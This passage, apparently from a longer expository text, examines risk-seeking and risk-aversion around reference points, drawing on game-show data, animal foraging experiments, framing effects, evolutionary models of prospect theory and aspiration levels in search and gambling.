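Losers accepted least often, even though the banker made them relatively generous offers. Winners also accepted less often than the neutral group. Losers were playing for less money, and people may be bolder with small sums, but that would not explain why winners, who were playing for more, accepted less often than the neutral group rather than more often.

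In the seventh round, a Dutch contestant named Frank opened the briefcase containing €500,000, and his average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He turned down €2,400, and then €3,500, which was more than the average of the three prizes left. He finally refused €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. In Germany, a lucky contestant named Susanne refused €125,000 for an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000, and won €150,000.

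Post and colleagues explain these patterns by a reference point that adjusts too slowly. They illustrate this with an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000, using the 1992 value function. A contestant whose reference point has fully adjusted to the average of €50,000 values the gamble the same as a sure €44,169, its certainty equivalent. An unlucky contestant whose reference point is still €75,000 sees the lower prize as a loss and the higher one as breaking even, and the certainty equivalent rises to €52,255. This contestant is risk-seeking because their prospects fell faster than their reference point after a bad round. A lucky contestant whose reference point is still €25,000 sees no possible loss, so the certainty equivalent is €47,745, which is closer to the average but still below it.

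By the same calculation, Susanne should have accepted the €125,000, because her gamble was worth only about €122,700 measured from €100,000. Slow adjustment of the reference point can make a winner less cautious, but not risk-seeking. Frank also took more risk than the 1992 curve predicts. Measured from €10,000, his last gamble was worth about €5,460, less than the €6,000 he refused. With a more strongly curved function, such as one with the average exponent of 0.71 for losses in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, the gamble would be worth about €6,240, so refusing €6,000 makes sense.

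To fit all the choices, Post and colleagues let the reference point depend on the current offer, on how the average prize had changed over the last two rounds and on how it had changed since the start. They found that the reference point stayed too high after losses and too low after gains. In the Dutch data, their model correctly predicted 85 per cent of decisions, compared with 76 per cent for expected utility theory. The model's extra parameters gave it more freedom to fit the data, and Post and colleagues accept that a more unusual utility function, with convex stretches that depended on earlier results, might do as well.

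The classroom games separate the size of the stakes from the contestant's luck. The average prize was about €40 in one series and about €400 in the other. On average, students stopped at the same point in both, and the highest offers they refused averaged 82.4 per cent of the mean remaining prize in the first series and 82.5 per cent in the second. They therefore seemed to respond to how a prize compared with the others in the same game. For example, €100 would have been a good result in the first series but a disappointing one in the second.

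Unlike a reference point that lags behind events, the target in the adjusted version of RS falls as the learner gathers evidence. Frank knew exactly what he could still win, so he had nothing left to learn about the odds.

### A target and a point of ruin

Some contestants may have had more than one reference point. According to Post and colleagues' summary, Steffen Andersen and colleagues found that British contestants seemed to judge a gamble by both its overall value and the chance of reaching a certain income. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Higgins, Kanze and colleagues, 2018) also suggests that people may use several reference points at once, and adds that the status quo is not always a neutral one.

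The managers March and Shapira described in 1987 and 1992 also have two reference points, and their attention shifts between a target and the danger of ruin. Suppose a firm wants to end the year with $10 million and fails if it ends below zero. It can choose a safe plan with a standard deviation of $1 million or a risky one with a standard deviation of $4 million. Under either plan, the possible results follow a bell curve, as in the model of the bird in winter.

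| Expected result | Chance of target: safe plan | Chance of target: risky plan | Chance of ruin: safe plan | Chance of ruin: risky plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 2.3% | 30.9% | under 0.1% | 2.3% |
| $3 million | under 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 22.7% |

Both firms are below their target. A manager who cares only about reaching the target should choose the risky plan for both, and one who cares only about avoiding ruin should choose the safe plan for both. A manager who cares equally about the two should choose the risky plan for the first firm, where it adds 29 percentage points to the chance of reaching the target and 2 to the chance of ruin. For the second firm, this manager should choose the safe plan, because the risky one adds only 4 points to the chance of reaching the target and 23 to the chance of ruin.

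Explaining risk-taking by what managers pay attention to may make the theory too flexible. If a struggling firm gambles or plays safe, either choice can be explained afterward by saying that its managers were focused on the target or on ruin. To test the idea, researchers have to measure or direct managers' attention before the managers choose.

X. T. Wang and Joseph Johnson proposed in 2012 that people use a minimum requirement, a status quo and a goal as reference points. In their theory, staying above the minimum matters most, then reaching the goal, then staying above the status quo. A change that crosses one of these points matters more than an equal change that crosses none.

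Suppose someone has $2,000, wants $2,300 and can take an even chance of winning or losing $400. If they need at least $1,800, they should refuse even though a win would reach their goal, because a loss would leave them below that minimum. If they need only $1,500, they should gamble, since they would still have enough after a loss. Prospect theory with the goal as its only reference point cannot distinguish these cases, because it does not include the minimum. Someone already below the minimum cannot fall through it, so, like people below the desperation threshold, they may have good reason to gamble.

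### Animals that get more or less than they expect

An experimenter cannot easily make an animal lose food it has already eaten, but can give it less than it has learned to expect. In 2002, Barnaby Marsh and Alex Kacelnik taught starlings to expect a certain amount of food, then offered them a choice between a fixed and a variable amount, with both options either better or worse than expected. The starlings were significantly more risk-seeking when the food was worse than expected, but not significantly risk-averse when it was better. The results therefore support only the prediction of risk-seeking below the reference point.

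In a 2006 study, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos gave capuchin monkeys tokens to trade for pieces of apple. One experimenter showed the monkey one piece and half the time added another. A second experimenter showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave one or two pieces with equal probability, but the monkeys traded with the first about 71 per cent of the time. In another test, both experimenters always handed over one piece, but one of them first showed two. The monkeys chose the experimenter who showed only one about 79 per cent of the time. They seemed to treat the number of pieces they were first shown as a reference point and to dislike getting fewer.

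Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected in 2008 that the monkeys may have disliked waiting. An experimenter who shows two pieces of food and gives one has to remove a piece first, which delays the delivery. After three experiments with monkeys and people, they concluded that differences in delay could explain the preferences without loss aversion.

In 2011, Lakshminarayanan, Chen and Santos gave monkeys a choice between a safe and a risky option with the same mean, which the 2006 experiments had not done. The safe experimenter always gave two pieces, and the risky one gave either one or three. When both began by showing one piece, the safe experimenter added one and the risky one added none or two. When both began with three, the safe experimenter removed one and the risky one removed none or two. The monkeys preferred the safe experimenter when they started from one piece and the risky experimenter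 when they started from three.

This result is harder to explain by delay. The safe experimenter always had to change the number of pieces, and the risky one did so only half the time, whether the change was a gain or a loss. A monkey that chose only to avoid waiting should have preferred the risky experimenter in both conditions. Of the animal experiments, this one most closely matches the human framing problems, because the final amounts were the same and only the starting display differed.

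Experiments on ants show how hard it can be to identify a reference point from choices alone. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021) trained black garden ants to associate one scent with a sugar solution of constant strength and another with a solution that alternated between low and high strength. The table shows how many ants chose the scent of the constant solution in four of the experiments.

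| Constant strength | Variable strengths | Chose constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 91% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.9 | about 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 or 2.0 | about 43% |

In the second row, the ants preferred the constant solution although the variable one was stronger on average. De Agrò and colleagues designed the third test to check whether ants perceive sweetness on a logarithmic scale. If they do, the two options should seem equally good, because the geometric mean of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.3. The ants had no clear preference. But loss aversion could produce much the same choices if the ants took the constant solution as their reference point. With the 1992 exponent and a loss-aversion coefficient of 3, the variable solution would seem as good as a constant strength of 0.42 in the first test, 0.49 in the second and 0.29 in the third. The ants would prefer the constant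 solution in the first two tests and be close to indifferent in the third. With the 1992 coefficient of 2.25, they would be close to indifferent in the second test as well, so this explanation needs somewhat stronger loss aversion. Both explanations predict a preference for the variable solution in the fourth test, but the ants showed no clear preference there.

Christine Constantinople, Alex Piet and Carlos Brody (2019) could estimate the whole value function in rats because each animal made a very large number of choices. The rats chose between guaranteed and uncertain amounts of water, with signals indicating the size and probability of each reward. They showed loss aversion, distorted probabilities and a reference point inside the range of rewards, so that a small amount of water could count as a loss. Their choices also depended on what had happened on earlier trials, which prospect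 theory with fixed preferences does not allow. A model in which the rats kept learning and judged each reward by a prospect-theory value function reproduced both the shape of their preferences and the changes from one trial to the next.

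## When switching is rational

Whether it makes sense to switch depends on what actually changes at the reference point. A bird that misses its requirement dies in the night, but nothing happens to a game-show contestant whose prize falls below last round's average. Economists judge such choices by their consistency. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, identify four main requirements behind expected utility theory. They run from the most disputed to the one that all theorists accept:

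- Cancellation: circumstances in which both options give the same result should not affect the choice. Someone who prefers prize A to prize B should also prefer winning A if it rains tomorrow to winning B if it rains, because on a dry day they get nothing either way.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Otherwise they might pay for a series of swaps that ends with the option they started with.
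- Dominance: a person should choose an option that is better in some circumstances and at least as good in all others.
- Invariance: two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice.

None of these requirements dictates the shape of a utility function. A bird that cares only about surviving the night ranks every option by its chance of survival, so its preferences are transitive. If it can feed only when it rains, the chance of rain reduces the value of every option in the same proportion, so their order stays the same, as cancellation requires. Extra food never lowers its chance of survival, and how the options are described cannot affect its choice because only its reserves at dusk matter. The bird can therefore take the sure food when it needs 8 units and gamble when it needs 15 without violating any of the four requirements. The same is true earlier in the day, when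 its utility function is S-shaped instead of a step.

This defence is almost too easy to make, because economists infer utility from choices and can find a utility curve to fit many consistent patterns. Houston and Rosenström distinguish economic rationality, which means maximising some utility function, from biological rationality, which means maximising reproductive value. In simple cases, an animal's reproductive value is the number of offspring it can expect in the rest of its life, given its present state. Biologists can define this without looking at the animal's choices. If a starling's consistent taste for variable food halved its number of offspring, the bird could still be economically rational but would not be biologically rational.

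### Seeking spread to avoid harm

If risk means the possibility of harm instead of the spread of outcomes, the bird doesn't switch between seeking and avoiding risk. Autzen measures harm by the probability of death, and the bird always chooses the food that makes death less likely.

Economists usually take a person's attitude to spread in outcomes as given. In the survival model, this attitude follows from the aim of staying alive. The bird therefore has a reason to gamble today and not tomorrow, beyond the mere preference that an S-shaped value function describes.

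Minimising harm is not always best for an animal either. Autzen discusses models by McNamara, Merad and Houston in which an animal may lose energy on average whichever food it chooses. It has the best chance of avoiding starvation if it chooses the steady food when its reserves are high, but it will have the most offspring if it chooses the variable food at every level of reserves. An animal that chooses the variable food when its reserves are high seeks both more spread and a greater danger of starving, yet its choice is biologically rational.

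### The same outcomes in different words

The expected-utility defence fails when only the description changes. In the disease problem, 200 survivors out of 600 are the same outcome as 400 deaths. Any utility function over final outcomes ranks the options the same way in both versions, so people who change their choice violate invariance.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from this. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by McNeil and colleagues in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of living five years, but 10 per cent of patients died during or soon after it. Eighteen per cent of people who read survival rates chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read the equivalent death rates. The difference was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

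The pair of choices that Tversky and Kahneman posed in 1981 shows that inconsistency can also cost money. The table gives each option's value under their 1992 value function, without probability weights.

| Choice | Popular option | Value | Other option | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $240 for certain | 124 | 25% chance of $1,000 | 109 |
| Loss | 75% chance of losing $1,000 | −737 | lose $750 for certain | −762 |
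| Both together | 25% chance of winning $240, 75% chance of losing $760 | −547 | 25% chance of winning $250, 75% chance of losing $750 | −540 |

Someone with this value function prefers the popular option in each separate choice, but prefers the other package when they see the combined results. By taking the sure $240, they give up $10 on average to avoid a gamble. They then accept another gamble with the same spread to avoid the sure loss, so they give up the $10 without reducing their overall risk.

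The switch itself causes this mistake. Someone who played safe both times would lose $510 for certain, and someone who gambled both times could win or lose as much as $1,000. Neither of them makes this mistake. Only the person who avoids risk with the gain and seeks it with the loss ends up $10 worse off than with another available package, whether they win or lose.

The popular package is worse in the sense that the other package gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, a relation called stochastic dominance. It would not always turn out worse, because Tversky and Kahneman assumed that a separate draw would settle each gamble. There is about a 19 per cent chance that the popular package would win $240 and the other would lose $750.

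Real payments did not prevent the mistake. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50 and told 126 people that one in ten of them would play for money. Sixty per cent chose the inferior package, and only 6 per cent chose the one that dominated it.

Even so, Tversky and Kahneman did not conclude that people who make such mistakes are necessarily irrational. Looking for every other way to describe a problem takes effort, so it can be reasonable to use the first description that comes to mind. Finding an inconsistency also doesn't always show how to correct it. Adding up the results of the two money choices shows which package is better, but seeing both versions of the disease problem shows people only that their answers conflict, not whether they should gamble.

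### Did natural selection favour prospect theory?

People may gamble when facing losses because doing so once helped their ancestors survive. McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov argued for this view in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2008), using a model based on the energy budget rule. In the model, a person needs a minimum amount of food to survive one period. Some of it comes from an unpredictable environment, and the rest comes from a source the person chooses, either safe or risky. As under the energy budget rule, the risky source gives the better chance of survival only when food is scarce.

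McDermott and colleagues compare three types of people. The bold always take risks, the meek never do, and "prospectors" take them only when food is scarce. Prospectors have an advantage if scarcity and plenty alternate faster than a species can evolve, and if people often live close to the minimum they need to survive. If food is nearly always plentiful, the meek do almost as well, and may do better if prospectors sometimes misjudge their situation. The argument also assumes that mental habits that evolved for finding food now govern other decisions, including political ones. McDermott and colleagues expect the switch to be clearest in matters of life and death.

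Houston, Fawcett and colleagues (2014), in *Clarifying the relationship between prospect theory and risk-sensitive foraging theory*, replied that the energy budget rule is rational but prospect theory is not. Their main objection is that the two theories have different reference points. In the foraging model, the reference point is a fixed amount of food at dusk. In prospect theory, it is usually a person's present state, and gains and losses are changes from that state.

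Prospect theory predicts the reflection effect at any level of wealth, while a survival curve produces it only near the curve's midpoint. The bird in the earlier example needs 10 units at dusk, has four hours left and gains one unit an hour on average. The table shows its chance of survival after a sure gain of 1 unit or a gamble with an even chance of gaining 2 units or nothing, and after a sure loss of 1 unit or a gamble with an even chance of losing 2 units or nothing.

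| Present reserves | Sure gain | Gamble on a gain | Sure loss | Gamble on a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.9% | 32.9% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 69.1% | 67.1% | 30.9% | 32.9% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 90.9% | 69.1% | 67.1% |

With 6 units, the bird should play safe with gains and gamble with losses, as prospect theory predicts. With 4 units, it should gamble in both cases, and with 8 it should play safe in both. The reflection effect would appear at every level of reserves only if the midpoint of the curve moved whenever the bird's reserves changed. Houston and colleagues point out that McDermott's model gives no reason why it should.

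The foraging model does not explain loss aversion either. If the bird must choose one food for the rest of the day, Stephens's model implies the opposite, that a gain matters more than an equal loss. Suppose the bird expects exactly the 10 units it needs with either food, and the two foods have standard deviations of 1 and 4. Its chance of survival is 50 per cent. One extra unit raises this to 84 per cent if it chooses the steady food, but one unit less lowers it only to 40 per cent if it chooses the variable food.

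Houston and colleagues also criticise the assumptions that give McDermott's survival curve its symmetrical S shape. The curve has that shape only if the animal cannot choose between foods later, gets no benefit from spare reserves the next morning, and has no upper or lower limit on what it can store. Changing any of these assumptions alters the curve and therefore the best attitude to risk.

These objections defeat the claim that the energy budget rule justifies prospect theory, but not the weaker claim that hunger could have favoured some willingness to gamble. McDermott and colleagues note that a person's needs can set the reference point. But if needs always set it, the model could not explain why people choose differently when the wording changes and their needs stay the same.

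In *Risk Attitudes in a Changing Environment* (2015), Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues proposed a different evolutionary explanation, in which recent gains and losses matter because they help predict the future. Their simulated animal dies if its reserves reach zero and reproduces if they reach an upper level. In each period, its reserves change by a fixed amount that depends on conditions, and conditions have an 85 per cent chance of staying the same in the next period. The animal is then offered a single gamble with the same mean as the fixed change.

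| Conditions | Sure change | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | lose 8 | 27% chance of losing 30 | gamble |
| Moderately bad | lose 2 | 7% chance of losing 30 | sure loss |
| Moderately good | gain 2 | 7% chance of gaining 30 | gamble |
| Very good | gain 8 | 27% chance of gaining 30 | sure gain |

These choices match the fourfold pattern, even though the animal judges every probability correctly. In very bad conditions, it is likely to starve before things improve unless it gambles and manages to keep its reserves. In moderately bad conditions, it can survive the small losses while it waits, and the next change is twice as likely to be for the better as for the worse. In moderately good conditions, the next change will probably be for the worse, so a gamble may be its best chance to reproduce in time. In very good conditions, it can expect to reproduce in time without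 taking risks.

In the model, an animal's best choice also depends on its past. An animal with reserves of 50 units should gamble if they have just fallen from 58 but play safe if they have just risen from 42, because it can expect more losses in the first case and more gains in the second.

Mallpress and colleagues found that this result depends on conditions lasting for some time but not too long. The pattern weakens if conditions have more than about a 30 per cent chance of changing in each period, because present conditions are then a poor guide to future ones. The pattern also requires gains and losses to roughly balance over the long run. An animal that loses energy on average should gamble in all four conditions, and one that gains energy on average should never gamble.

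Even where the pattern appears, the animal gains little by following it, so the model may not explain the strong preferences that people sometimes show. Mallpress and colleagues do not claim that the model is the correct explanation. If it is, people may have inherited a tendency that suits environments where losses usually signal more losses to come. But the wording of the disease problem is no evidence of further losses, so the tendency would explain why people answer inconsistently, but their answers would still be inconsistent.

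### Goals that people choose for themselves

An aspiration level needs a different justification from a survival threshold, because people don't starve when they miss a goal they chose themselves. Simon justified it as a way to limit searches that would otherwise be impossibly long. Looking eight moves ahead for each player in the middle of a chess game might involve 10²⁴ possible sequences. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of two positions when he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible move.

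An aspiration level can even be optimal if a person knows enough about the offers they might get. Simon proved that a house seller should accept any offer above the average they would get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, each is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must accept the last. The third offer will average $15,000, so that is the lowest price to accept on the second day. Because the second offer might be higher than that, waiting on the first day is worth $16,250 on average, which is the lowest price to accept that day.

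A seller who follows this plan gets $16,953 on average, while one who holds out for $19,500 on the first two days gets $15,463. So the right aspiration level depends on the available opportunities and falls as they run out. A seller who doesn't know the odds can approximate it by adjusting the minimum price as offers come in, as Simon suggested.

This argument supports searching among unfamiliar options and stopping at a good one, but not choosing an option because its outcomes vary more. Simon also suggested that a two-step value function could approximate a strongly concave one, because extra money above the goal is worth little. That approximation can mislead someone who is below the goal. Suppose the true value of an amount is its square root, the goal is 100, and the choice is between a sure 64 and an even chance of 28 or 100. The sure amount is worth 8 and the gamble about 7.6, so the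 person should take the sure 64. The two-step function favors the gamble because only the gamble can reach 100.

This mistake becomes more dangerous as the goal gets higher. Suppose someone with $1,000 bets on red at American roulette, using bold play to get the best chance of reaching a goal.

| Goal | Reaches goal | Loses everything | Average amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | 77.1% | 22.9% | $964 |
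| $2,000 | 47.4% | 52.6% | $947 |
| $10,000 | 8.2% | 91.8% | $819 |

If the person will die without a $10,000 operation and has no other way to pay for it, it is worth giving up $1,000 for an 8 per cent chance of getting the money. If they merely want $10,000, the $1,000 they already have is still useful. If having no money is assigned a value of zero, the gamble makes sense only if $10,000 is worth more than 12.5 times as much to them as $1,000. With a concave value function it is worth at most ten times as much, so something important would have to change between the two amounts, and setting a goal does not by itself cause that change.

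An unrealistic goal does less damage to someone who is only searching than to a gambler. The seller who held out for $19,500 lost about $1,500 on average, and a learner using RS with an unattainable target explores forever but still collects rewards. The gambler with the $10,000 goal usually ends up with nothing. Unlike the bird, however, the gambler can lower the goal.

A rule about needs does not automatically apply to wants such as consumer purchases, although Mishra extended it to them. Houston and Rosenström suggest that a model with two thresholds might help explain problem gambling. People may start gambling to gain something extra and continue after heavy losses because they need to escape ruin, and the second motive can be reasonable even if the first was not.

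A wish to break even can have the same effect as a goal that is too high. Tversky and Kahneman imagine someone who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a final $10 bet that could win it all back. Under the 1992 value function, without probability weights, a person who measures from their present wealth should accept only if the horse has at least an 18 per cent chance of winning. If they measure from their wealth that morning, a 6 per cent chance is enough, even though the bet loses money on average when the chance is below 6.7 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman report that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

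Tversky and Kahneman allow that a reference point could matter by changing how an outcome feels. Someone who would go home happy after breaking even, and about equally miserable after losing $140 or $150, has a reason to make the final bet. To judge whether the bettor would really feel this way, they recommend asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" If the bettor will have forgotten the $140 by the following week, a chance of brief relief is a poor reason to risk more money.
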